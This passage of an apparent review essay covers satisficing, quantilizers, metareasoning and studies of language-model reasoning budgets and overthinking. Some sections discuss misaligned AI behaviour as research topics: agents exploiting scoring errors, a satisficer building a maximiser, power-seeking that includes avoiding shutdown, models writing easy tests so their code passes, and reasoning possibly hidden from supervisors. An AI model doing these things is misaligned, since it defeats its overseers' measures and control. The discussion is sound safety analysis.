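Some researchers have proposed satisficing even for machines that could keep searching. They worry that the score an agent maximises only approximates what its designers want. A higher score usually means a better result among ordinary actions, but the action with the highest score may exploit a mistake in the scoring. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four ways that selecting for a measure can make that measure less reliable, and argues that they tend to appear one after another as optimisation becomes stronger.

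Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a response. Its designer supplies a base distribution P, which gives the probability of each action under some fairly safe way of behaving, such as imitating a person. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and draws an action at random from that part in proportion to P. For any set of actions X, this guarantees that

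probability of choosing from X ≤ P(X) / q

Suppose a person would take a disastrous action once in a million decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then take one at most once in 10,000 decisions, even if every disastrous action has a very high score. A maximiser would take a disastrous action every time if that action had the highest score. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The chosen apple is very likely safe, although nobody has inspected any of the apples.

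A quantilizer is closely related to the agent in the search model. An agent that draws options at random from P and takes the first one above its aspiration level is a quantilizer, with q equal to the chance that an option passes. At an aspiration level of 0.80, q is 0.2, and a dangerous option becomes at most five times as likely as under P. At 0.98, it becomes at most 50 times as likely. This limit is 1/q, which is also the average number of options the agent examines. Cheaper computation makes a higher aspiration level worthwhile, but every increase weakens the safety guarantee, so a designer who wants that guarantee has to keep the level below the most profitable one.

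The guarantee depends on choosing q and P well, and neither is easy to choose. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to agents whose observed reward is sometimes wrong. For example, 100 situations might have an observed reward above a threshold, with one of them having the highest reading only because a sensor is broken. A maximiser would stay in that situation, while an agent that chooses at random among the 100 would end up there 1% of the time. The paper leaves open how an agent could set its own threshold as it learns.

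The guarantee weakens further on long tasks. If an agent quantilizes each step separately, a harmful plan that needs six particular steps can become up to (1/q)⁶ times as likely as under P, or a million times as likely when q = 0.1. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but the agent then has to evaluate complete plans in advance.

Language models have made a version of the method easy to run. A program can draw n answers from a model and return the one with the highest score, which makes any kind of answer at most n times as likely as in a single draw. With 16 answers, a harmful reply that the model writes once in 100,000 attempts is returned at most once in 6,250. How useful this limit is depends on whether the model's ordinary behaviour is safe. A model that mainly imitates human writing is closer to Taylor's base distribution than a model later trained heavily to get high scores, because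 the second model may already have learned to exploit errors in the scoring.

In 2024, Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and Oliver described an agent whose aspiration level is a target range for the expected totals of several quantities, with no reward for going beyond it. If one action leads to an expected total of 2 and another to 10, the agent can meet a target of 6 by choosing each half the time. Many policies usually meet the target, so the designers have the agent prefer cautious ones, such as those that change its surroundings less.

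SITAlign, which Chehade and colleagues proposed in 2025, steers a language model while it writes an answer. It maximises one objective, such as helpfulness, and requires the others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a threshold. They took the idea from Simon's account of how people handle several goals at once. In their tests, it was more helpful than a leading rival method while meeting the harmlessness threshold. It offers less protection than a quantilizer against errors in the main objective's score, because it maximises that score. It also relies on an accurate measure of harm, since an answer wrongly scored as harmless passes the threshold.

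### Can a modest agent still be dangerous?

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser or build one. For example, an agent that has to make at least 100 paperclips could meet this standard very reliably by building a machine that makes as many as possible, since the standard doesn't penalise extra paperclips. Simon's house seller doesn't face this problem because she can only accept or reject the offers that arrive, whereas an agent that designs its own options can include very powerful ones.

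Using a quantilizer partly addresses this objection. If people respond to such a request by building an unrestrained maximiser only once in ten million cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 100,000. But this protection depends on that response being rare. An engineer who has to schedule deliveries would normally install optimisation software, and a base distribution that imitates engineers would include this. The guarantee also covers only the quantilizer's own choice, and a program it builds need not quantilize. An upper limit, such as a target of 100 to 110 paperclips, removes the reward for making more, but an agent might still build elaborate machinery to make sure it had counted correctly.

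*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) makes a more general objection. It argues that any decision rule, maximising or not, tends to gain power if a change of goal can redirect it towards different outcomes and most of those outcomes are available only to an agent that keeps its power. For example, suppose an agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves nine others open. Across all the ways of assigning ten different utilities to these outcomes, a maximiser accepts being switched off in a tenth of cases. A satisficer that picks at random among the good enough outcomes also does so a tenth of the time on average, so satisficing alone makes no difference here.

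A quantilizer can do better if its base distribution favours being switched off. Suppose that P gives being switched off a probability of one half and divides the rest equally among the other nine outcomes. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 then accepts being switched off half the time, averaged over all the assignments. With q = 0.1, it does so only about 14% of the time, close to the maximiser's 10%. A cautious base distribution therefore protects against power-seeking only if the agent selects weakly, which also limits how much it can improve on that distribution.

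The argument counts every assignment of utilities equally, but designers don't pick goals at random, and they can train an agent to accept being switched off. The result shows that satisficing alone doesn't make an agent safe, but it doesn't show how likely any particular system is to seek power.

A more practical obstacle is the loss of performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects a general limit on how strongly an agent optimises, because the limit would weaken its planning on every task, including harmless ones, and it expects this loss to outweigh the gain in safety. It sees more promise in shortening the agent's planning horizon during training, so that the agent doesn't learn from results that come much later. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on a language model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training,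 such a model can learn to write easy tests that its program will pass. They instead rewarded each step according to a supervisor's approval and ignored the later result, which removed the incentive to write easy tests without limiting how good the tests could be.

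## When a machine should stop thinking

A satisficing agent stops searching when an option meets its aspiration level. An agent can also decide when to stop by estimating, before each further step, whether the step is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the time and computation it uses. Computer scientists call the expected improvement minus a penalty for those resources the value of computation, and they call reasoning about what to compute next metareasoning. Language models have made the question of when to stop practical, because they can write thousands of tokens before they answer and each token costs money.

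### What one more computation is worth

Suppose an agent has to choose between two options. Option A is worth 10. Option B is worth 14 with probability 0.2 and 6.5 otherwise, so its average value is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 6.5 = 8. If the agent has to choose now, it takes A.

Now suppose a computation, such as a longer search, would reveal what B is worth. One time in five the agent would switch to B and get 14, and otherwise it would keep A and get 10. Its average result would be 10.8, which is 0.8 more than it would get by taking A at once. If running the computation reduces the result by 0.5, its value is 0.3 and the agent should run it. If running it reduces the result by 1, its value is −0.2 and the agent should take A at once.

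De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the general rule. In simplified form, the value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = E[value of the best option after c] − value of the best option now − cost(c)

The agent carries out the computation with the highest value, and acts when no computation has a positive value. A computation is therefore worth doing only if it might change the agent's choice. If the agent expects option A to be worth at least 9, and option B could never be worth more than 9, learning B's exact value would gain nothing, however uncertain the agent was about it.

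### Why machines have to estimate it

The example has one computation with two possible results. A real agent can usually choose among many computations, and each result affects which one is worth doing next. Ten computations can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, even before accounting for their different results. Finding the best plan is usually a bigger problem than the original decision, which leads back to the regress of deciding how to decide.

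Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who developed the theory around 1990, proposed a shortcut in which the agent estimates the value of each computation as if it would have to act immediately afterwards, so it never plans a sequence of computations. Their program for the board game Othello used these estimates and beat an alpha-beta program while searching far fewer positions.

A one-step estimate goes wrong when two computations help only in combination. Suppose an agent must choose between A, which is worth 10, and B, which is worth 12 if it passes two tests and nothing otherwise. B has an even chance of passing each test, and each test uses computation worth 0.1. Passing one test raises B's average value from 3 to 6, which is still below 10, so the one-step estimate shows no benefit from testing and the agent takes A. But B passes both tests a quarter of the time, and choosing it then gains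 2 over A, for an average gain of 0.5. The agent runs the second test only if B passes the first, so testing uses computation worth 0.15 on average, and the plan's net gain is 0.35.

Anytime algorithms make the problem easier. An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever something interrupts it, and it improves the answer if it has more time. A chess program that deepens its search in stages works this way, since it can always play the best move from the last completed stage. A designer can measure in advance how fast the answers usually improve and compare this with the cost of waiting. In this invented example, a program plans a delivery route and each second of planning costs 3 points:

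| Seconds of planning | Quality of the route | Quality minus the cost of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 77 |
| 2 | 90 | 84 |
| 3 | 95 | 86 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 85.5 |

The program should stop after three seconds, because a fourth would improve the route by only 2.5 points. A one-step estimate finds the right stopping point here because each second improves the route less than the one before.

### From AI to psychology and back

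Psychologists have applied this framework from AI to people. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) uses it to explain how people choose between strategies for solving a problem. In their model, people learn from experience to predict how well and how fast each strategy will work, instead of fully analyzing the costs and benefits. Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum propose that people combine this kind of learning with a limited amount of fresh evaluation.

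*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* reviews other uses of the value of computation in psychology, including models of planning, mental effort and memory. People trying to recall a name often feel that they know it, and in the memory model this feeling indicates whether further search is likely to succeed. They can then give up early on names they probably never learned.

De Sabbata and colleagues, including Griffiths, brought the framework back to machines. They describe their method as inspired by cognitive science but trace the concept to Russell and Wefald. Because AI and cognitive science borrowed from each other, success with language models is good evidence for the principle but much weaker evidence that engineers needed to study people to find it.

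### Charging a language model for its words

De Sabbata and colleagues trained language models to reason at length only when it helps. They score a piece of written reasoning by

log p(answer | question, reasoning) − log p(answer | question) − charge × number of tokens

where p is the model's own probability of producing the correct answer. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning helped. To take invented numbers, suppose that 100 tokens of reasoning raise this probability from 10% to 90%. The gain is log 9, or about 2.2. With a charge of 0.01 per token, the reasoning costs 1 and scores 1.2. If the same number of tokens only raised the probability from 90% to 99%, the gain would be 0.1 and the score −0.9.

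In training, the model writes four pieces of reasoning for each question. The program keeps those that score above the average for that question and trains the original model on them. It runs this process five times. The researchers used two small Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and questions on school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared their method with STaR, which also trains a model on its own reasoning but keeps any reasoning that leads to a correct answer, regardless of length.

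| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens written per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Worked examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Charge for tokens | 50.1% | 171 |
| 8 billion parameters | Worked examples in the prompt | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Charge for tokens | 63.5% | 146 |

The new method used 23% and 32% fewer tokens than STaR, and 35% and 42% fewer than prompting with examples. It was slightly more accurate than STaR, but the difference is within the margin of error. The models also learned to vary the length of their reasoning. On questions it could already answer without reasoning, the smaller model wrote up to about half as much as on the others.

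The researchers set the charge in these experiments so that gains and charges would be of similar size. The value of computation should instead use the money each token costs the owner or the time it keeps the user waiting. The charge is also fixed during training, so users have no direct way to adjust how sparingly the model uses tokens if the money or time per token changes. Training compares only the model's own attempts at a question, so it favours the most economical of them, even if that attempt is longer than necessary.

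### A change of strategy without a charge

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) suggests that a model may not need a penalty for computation. Language models in the study received puzzles that resemble finding which two switches control a lamp. The model gets records of the switches' positions and of whether the lamp was on. It also gets the rule, for example that the lamp is on only when both of the right switches are on.

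The model can solve the puzzle in two natural ways. It can check one pair of switches at a time against all the records, or it can take one record at a time and eliminate every pair that conflicts with it, which means keeping track of the remaining pairs. With 3 switches there are 3 pairs, but with 16 there are 120.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, and the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B on 3,000 puzzles. The models mostly checked pairs when there were few switches and moved towards elimination as the number grew, although their training had included no explicit reward for using less computation.

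The change also depended on the rule. Suppose 8 of the 16 switches are on and the lamp is lit. This leaves 28 of the 120 possible pairs if the lamp needs both of the right switches on, but 64 if it needs exactly one of them on, so elimination works more slowly in the second case. Under this kind of rule, the DeepSeek models used elimination less often and the Qwen models almost never did. Hu and colleagues conclude that economical use of computation can emerge by itself when models reason at length.

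The experiment doesn't show that the models were sensitive to cost, because it varied the rule and the size of the puzzle but never the price of a token or the number of tokens available. A model might switch to elimination because checking many pairs leads to mistakes, or because the solutions to large puzzles in its training data use elimination. A direct test would change the price and keep the puzzle the same. An agent that weighs costs should write less when tokens become more expensive, just as the best aspiration level falls when each look costs more.

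Hu and colleagues themselves offer another explanation for the longer reasoning on large puzzles. The models may have trouble keeping track of intermediate results without writing them down. The strategies were also measured imprecisely. Another language model classified the answers, and it agreed with human labels on 86 of a sample of 100.

### One budget for a whole exam

When several problems share one token budget, it is easier to see what a model gives up by working on one of them. Suppose a model has 3,000 tokens for three questions. The first is worth 2 points and needs 2,500 tokens, the second is worth 10 and needs 1,500, and the third is worth 8 and needs 1,000. A model that works in order uses 2,500 tokens on the first question, has too few left for either of the others, and finishes with 2 points. If it skips the first question, it can answer the other two and get 18 points, which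 is what it gives up by answering the first.

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on exams of this kind, with 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model received all the questions, their point values and its total budget, and could work in any order. The researchers counted a question as covered if the model spent at least 200 tokens on it or came back to it.

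| Model | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55% | 49% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90% | 72% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 52% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 67% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 64% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 64% | 45% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 64% | 48% | 29% |

For the five open models that the researchers ran themselves (the first five rows), average coverage fell from 80% with 5 questions to 40% with 20. A model that can answer only eight of 20 questions within its limit should leave out the other twelve, so the drop isn't a mistake in itself, and the model should be judged on which eight it chooses.

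The models largely chose the questions that came first. The order in which they worked correlated at 0.68 with the order on the page, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers assigned points at random, the correlation between a question's points and the tokens used on it was 0.00 with 5 questions and only 0.11 with 20.

Fan and colleagues also had each model answer every question separately with a large budget, to estimate how many tokens each question needed. They could then rank the questions by points per token. In one set of 10-question exams, the models' choices overlapped 59% with the best ones, no more than chance. About a third of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with the large budget.

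The order of the questions had a large effect on scores. When easy questions carried the most points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower on average if the hard questions came first. An agent free to choose its own order should do about equally well either way. In the exams with 20 questions, every model would have scored higher, by an average of 5 percentage points, if it had answered each question separately with an equal share of the budget, although some of that gain may come from avoiding confusion between questions.

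Advising the open models to plan raised their coverage from 40% to 54% in the longest exams, but they spread their effort more evenly without directing it towards valuable questions. A smaller test with computer code showed the same pattern.

### How both findings can hold

The puzzles tested how a model works on a given problem, while the exams tested whether it would leave that problem for a better one. A model can be good at working on a problem but bad at deciding when to leave it. Fan and colleagues' results support this explanation, because harder questions received more tokens when an exam had only 5 questions. This relation weakened as the exams got longer, which suggests that the models keep going once they start a hard question, rather than deciding in advance that it deserves more work.

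Training may explain the difference. Developers usually reward a reasoning model separately for each problem it gets right. This encourages the model to learn which method suits a large puzzle, and somewhat encourages brevity, since the model earns nothing if it reaches its length limit before answering. But working too long on one problem never reduces its reward on another.

The studies used different tasks, and neither tested the leading closed models. Fan and colleagues didn't give the exams to people, so their results don't show that people would divide a budget better.

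### Training a model to skip

A model can learn to skip problems. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on exams of three mathematics problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens per exam. Before each problem, the model either predicts whether the solution will take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or skips the problem. The researchers first trained it on examples labelled with the number of tokens that successful solutions had used, or with "skip" if the model had failed every attempt. A second stage of training rewarded a correct answer only if the model had also predicted the correct token range.

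The table gives average scores out of 3 for the same problems in two orders, one mixing easy and hard problems and the other putting harder ones earlier. The second row shows a version trained in two similar stages but without predictions of the computation needed.

| Version | Mixed order, 1,024 tokens | Harder first, 1,024 tokens | Mixed order, 512 tokens | Harder first, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
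| Before training | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Trained without cost predictions | 1.21 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Trained with cost predictions | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement came from training on exams, whether or not the model also predicted token use. Predicting token use slightly lowered the score at the budget used in training, but raised it considerably when that budget was halved. With 512 tokens, the trained model also scored higher than DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters but was not trained for this task. The trained model still outscored its untrained version on exams with four and five problems.

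This solves only part of the difficulty that Fan and colleagues found. Zhao and colleagues' model has to take the problems in the given order, so it can skip a hard one but cannot do the most valuable one first. It also cannot return to a problem it has skipped, and it has to decide whether to skip before it starts, whereas a person taking an exam might look at a problem for a minute before giving up.

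### Thinking too long and too little

Even with a single question and no shared budget, models often keep reasoning after they have found the answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) cut off a model's written reasoning after each step and made it answer from what it had so far. The paper distinguishes verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but keeps the right answer, from harmful overthinking, in which the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it. In one example, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared. It later changed its answer to herring, although it explained that herring would increase.

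The possible gain in accuracy from stopping in time looks large. With its normal reasoning, Qwen3 was right on 58.3% of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. It would have been right on 91.7% if it had stopped as soon as it reached the correct answer. On a set of difficult science questions, the figures were 55.8% and 77.9%.

We shouldn't expect a usable stopping rule to achieve this, because the researchers needed the correct answer to find the stopping point. The method also counts lucky guesses as successes. With four possible answers, a model that guessed three times at random would be right at least once 58% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common when models had to write their own answer than when they chose from a list, which luck alone would not explain. The competition answers are also hard to guess. Still, the gains are an upper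 limit on what better stopping could bring.

Simple stopping rules made the models less accurate than having no rule. One rule stopped the models once their answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. In tests on questions with images, waiting for five unchanged steps cut the reasoning from an average of 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for two cut the reasoning to 5.1 steps and accuracy to 63.2%. An answer that stays the same for a while may still be wrong, and a model that stops then can't correct it.

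*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models for both kinds of error, thinking too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones. One easy question asked for the length of a one-metre rod in centimetres, while the hard questions came from logic, games and mathematics competitions. The large Qwen3-235B model can run with or without written reasoning. On easy questions, reasoning used 1,632 tokens per question and raised accuracy only from 96.9% to 98.3%. On hard questions, it raised accuracy from 18.9% to 55.5%.

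That second gain is exaggerated because the researchers chose as hard questions only types of task on which a small model with reasoning had clearly beaten this same large model without reasoning. This selection doesn't affect the results for easy questions. No model did well on both kinds of question while staying brief on the easy ones, but the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have a better balance.

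Agents can waste effort on reading as well as on reasoning. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) describes an agent that spent several minutes rereading a project before changing two lines to replace one icon on a web page with another already used there. Yin and Feng propose that an agent estimate what a task needs, try the smallest plan that might work, and look further only if a check fails. On 121 simulated edits, this method got every edit right and cut costs by 85% compared with the strongest non-adaptive method, but by only 16% compared with one that already adjusted its reading to the task. In a test with a real GPT-4o agent, they found milder over-reading. The method needs a reliable check, such as a program's test suite, because without one the agent can't tell that its small plan has failed.

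### Knowing when to interrupt

Better stopping rules take into account what further reasoning is likely to achieve. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two confidence thresholds. The upper one ends the reasoning when the model is confident enough in its answer. The lower one ends it when confidence is too low for the number of tokens already used, and rises as the reasoning continues. For example, the model might stop and treat a problem as solved when confidence reaches 0.9, or as hopeless if confidence is still below 0.4 halfway through the token budget. The lower threshold plays a similar role to the feeling of knowing in the model of memory search.

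The two thresholds save tokens on different problems. When three quarters of the problems were solvable, the upper threshold produced most of the savings. When half or more were unsolvable, it saved little by itself, because the model's confidence rarely rose high enough to stop it and it usually used its whole budget. In those cases, adding the lower threshold cut token use considerably at similar accuracy.

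A user of this method states what rate of errors from early stopping she will accept, and the program finds thresholds that meet it on a set of test questions. An error rate of 4% on 50 questions could easily be luck, so the program adds a safety margin that depends on the number of questions. The margin kept the error rate on new questions below the user's limit. Without it, the rate was often higher than the limit.

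This guarantee depends on new questions resembling the test questions. The lower threshold became less reliable when the program set it on problems with short solutions and then used it on problems with long ones. Wang and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and science, where a model's confidence in a single final answer is relatively easy to measure.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, developed a rule for agents that act many times in one task. A small model reads the agent's reasoning as it appears and decides after every 16 tokens whether to stop it. The researchers trained the stopping rule on recorded decisions, for which they knew what the agent would have done after each part of its reasoning. Stopping at checkpoint t earns

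γ^t × agreement

where agreement is 1 if the agent's action matches the one it would take after its full reasoning and 0 if it doesn't. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes waiting costly. With γ = 0.99, waiting for ten more checkpoints multiplies the reward by about 0.90. If the chance of agreement is 80% now, waiting pays only if that chance will be above about 88%.

In a simulated online shop, an agent using Qwen3.8-27B completed 43.0% of its tasks with full reasoning and 13.2% with none. With the stopping rule, it completed 42.8% and used 42% fewer reasoning tokens than with full reasoning. With a fixed limit that used nearly as many tokens as the rule, it completed 39.0%, so choosing when to stop accounted for much of the benefit. In a simulated science laboratory, the rule cut tokens by about half, but the success rate fell from 52.1% to 49.2%.

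Users can change γ after training, so one stopping rule can serve users who value time differently. The main weakness is that the rule learns to preserve what the agent would have done anyway. Oh and Lee reduced this problem by training on successful tasks, but successful tasks can still include poor actions.

### When the tokens no longer show the work

These methods measure thinking by the number of written tokens, which is becoming less reliable as models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Some developers also hide the reasoning their models do write. Oh and Lee could not read the internal reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so they turned it off and asked the model to write a plan instead. Their rule shortened the plans by about a fifth with almost no loss of success, but this doesn't show that the rule could control hidden reasoning.

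A developer can count and charge for tokens that are hidden from the user, but reasoning that a model does inside its network without writing it down doesn't add to the token count. An ordinary language model does a similar amount of arithmetic for each token however much reasoning goes into it, so a model that can answer at once uses less computation. The token count is therefore still a fairly good measure of a model's computation, but a poor measure of how much the model has considered. It also can't be used on its own to compare computation between models, since a network with 27 billion parameters that uses all of them does about 16 times as much arithmetic per token as one with 1.7 billion.

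Experiments that infer effort from tokens are therefore harder to interpret. A model in Fan and colleagues' exams may have judged some questions without writing its judgment down and decided to skip them, but it lost points when hard questions came first, so any such judgment was poor. Stopping rules based on the written reasoning also have less information to use if the text leaves out important steps.

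Penalizing a model for each token it uses might make this worse by encouraging it to leave out steps that a supervisor would want to read. None of these studies tested whether it does. An engineer who runs the model can measure its running time and energy use directly, which gives a better estimate of the resources used than a token count but doesn't reveal the missing steps.

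## Tasks where thinking harms people, tried on language models

Reasoning sometimes leads language models to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and it would help to know in advance which tasks cause this. Psychologists have found several kinds of task in which people do worse when they think a problem through, especially in words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether written reasoning also makes language models worse at six of them. Griffiths worked on the study, which directly tests his view that machines should resemble people mainly where they share human limits.

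### Six tasks and their results

In the original experiments, people had to do the following:

1. Judge whether a new string of letters follows the same hidden rules as earlier strings. People did worse when the experimenters asked them to put their thinking into words, although studies of this effect disagree.
2. Pick out a face they have seen before. People do worse if they have described the face in words.
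3. Learn which category each object belongs to when a simple rule has exceptions. People who try to explain the categories learn more slowly because they keep looking for a general rule.
4. Judge whether two statements contradict each other. People miss more contradictions if they first explain how both statements could be true.
5. Estimate how much water a glass needs so that it would spill at the same angle as another glass. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words.
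6. Choose the best of four apartments after seeing 48 facts for four seconds each. People chose better after a distracting task than after deliberating.

Liu and colleagues rebuilt each task on a larger scale and had models answer either at once or after writing out their reasoning. For the letter-string task, they generated 100 artificial grammars. Each grammar is a diagram of points joined by lettered arrows, and a string is correct if its letters follow a route along the arrows from start to finish. A model saw 15 correct strings before judging a new one. Each incorrect string differed from a correct one by a single letter.

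Three models took part in all six tasks. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it.

| Task | Problems | Models tested | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | 4,400 | 9 | 87.5% → 64.4% | 65.9% → 67.7% | 70.7% → 62.7% |
| Faces | 500 | 6 | 64.0% → 51.2% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 44.0% → 29.6% |
| Exceptions (passes needed to learn a list) | 240 lists | 3 | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
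| Contradictions | 3,216 | 6 | 53.2% → 93.9% | 65.2% → 67.5% | 62.7% → 58.8% |
| Water glasses | 100 | 5 | 38% → 40% | 42% → 38% | 42% → 38% |
| Apartments | 300 | 4 | 61% → 63% | 64% → 76% | 55% → 64% |

The contradiction figures are for the largest of three sources of statements, and the apartment figures are averages over three levels of difficulty.

Reasoning clearly hurt performance in the first three tasks. Eight models judged the letter strings both with and without reasoning, and all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less accurate with it. The largest gap involved o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that always reasons. It was right on 57.7% of a subset of 440 strings, while GPT-4o was right on 94.0% without reasoning. These are different models, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 62.5% when it reasoned, so reasoning probably accounts for most of the gap.

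In the face task, the models saw a face and had to find the same person among five pictures that all fitted one verbal description. All six models did worse with reasoning, although one of the drops could easily be due to chance.

In the task with exceptions, each list contained ten vehicles. One feature matched the correct category 80% of the time, three were irrelevant, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. The models received feedback after every answer and went through the list up to 15 times. Without reasoning, GPT-4o usually got everything right by the second or third pass. With reasoning, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by relying on the 80% feature alone. Reasoning no longer hurt accuracy when the instructions said to match licence plates. The model could therefore reach the right answers by reasoning, but by default it looked for a rule.

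The other three tasks gave mixed results. Reasoning greatly improved GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B at spotting contradictions, but made Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro slightly worse on the two larger sources. It helped the Claude models choose apartments, but Llama often failed to give any answer after reasoning. The water-glass task showed no clear effect, but with 100 problems the margin of error on each change is roughly 13 percentage points, so a drop as large as GPT-4o's in the face task could have gone undetected.

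### Why some results carried over

Liu and colleagues attribute the first three results to limits of language that people and models share. Words describe the fine details of a face poorly. People and models can easily put a simple, broad rule into words, but they struggle to do so for a complicated grammar or arbitrary exceptions.

The causes of human failure in the other three tasks don't apply to models. The people who judged contradictions had no training in logic, whereas models are trained on a great deal of it. People choosing an apartment had to rely on an overall impression because they couldn't remember 48 facts, but a model can reread all 320 facts in its version of the task. With the glasses, reasoning in words keeps people from using their physical sense of tilting a glass, which a model doesn't have.

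If thinking harms people on a task, it should also harm language models when the cause is the task or verbal reasoning itself. It shouldn't when the cause is a human limit that models don't share, or when verbal reasoning displaces an ability that people have and models don't.

Humans and models may do worse on the face task for different reasons. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, review a large replication of the human experiment. In 31 laboratories, describing a face immediately after seeing it lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points. When people waited 20 minutes before describing it, the drop was 16 points across 22 laboratories. The human effect depends heavily on timing. Liu and colleagues gave the models no delay, and the first picture was still available while the model reasoned, so the models' errors probably didn't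 come from a description interfering with a fading memory.

The explanation also leaves much room for interpreting results. Training in logic is supposed to explain why reasoning helped GPT-4o find contradictions, yet Liu and colleagues suggest that the drops in performance for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini may mirror the human effect. They also acknowledge that adapting the last three tasks for models may have removed whatever causes the harm. For the apartment task, they suggest testing an agent with limited memory. If their account is right, deliberation should start to harm such an agent once it has to rely on an overall impression.

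The researchers checked whether psychology had led them to tasks where reasoning is unusually harmful. They took their 50 differences in performance between answering with and without reasoning, and compared them with 378 from an earlier survey of the technique. In 100,000 random samples of 50 from the survey, none had a larger average drop, and only 11 had as many drops. This is good evidence that the human findings were a better guide than picking tasks at random, but it is weaker than 50 independent results would be, because the differences come from only six tasks and often from the same models.

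### Predicting new cases

A stronger test is to predict how reasoning affects a task outside the original six. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) did this for implicit bias, meaning automatic associations between social groups and other ideas. Many psychologists think people pick up these associations from patterns in what they see and read, much as they pick up the pattern in letter strings. If reasoning disrupts the use of such patterns, it should also reduce implicit bias.

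In one of their tests, a model received a list of words about careers and families and assigned each word to a man's or a woman's name, such as Ben or Julia. The bias score is

share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

A score of 1 means a complete stereotype, and 0 means no bias. A model that assigns six of seven career words to Ben and five of seven family words to Julia scores 0.57. Apsel and Jones ran tests of this kind 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes.

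| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The prediction was correct for the OpenAI and Claude models but not for the other two. The OpenAI comparison again uses two different models, while the Claude comparison uses one model with reasoning switched on and off.

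A second experiment suggests that the prediction succeeded for the wrong reason. Some neutral words usually appear near good or bad ones, as "restore" does with "peace" and "cause" with "damage". If reasoning generally weakened associations learned from text, it should have weakened these too, but it had no reliable effect on them in any of the models. Apsel and Jones think reasoning may instead give a model a chance to apply values from its training. Developers train models to avoid stereotypes but have no reason to train them not to associate "cause" with damage.

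This counts against extending Liu and colleagues' account to every kind of statistical association. It is weaker evidence against the account itself, because the letter-string task requires a model to learn a new pattern from the examples it is given, whereas the model learned the associations in its original training.

Two studies of learning from examples are closer to the original tasks. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave eight models records of play from chess, poker, dice games and blackjack, with unusual hidden rules added, and asked them to work out the rules. Most models found over 90% of the ordinary rules. For one special chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time.

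This looks like the result for exceptions, but the reasoning models differed from the others in more than reasoning. For instance, the version of DeepSeek-R1 in the study was far smaller than DeepSeek-V3 in the other group. Every model also had to state the rule in words, so the experiment didn't compare verbal judgments with non-verbal ones.

Jin and colleagues offer a simple model of how reasoning can make an answer worse:

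new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise

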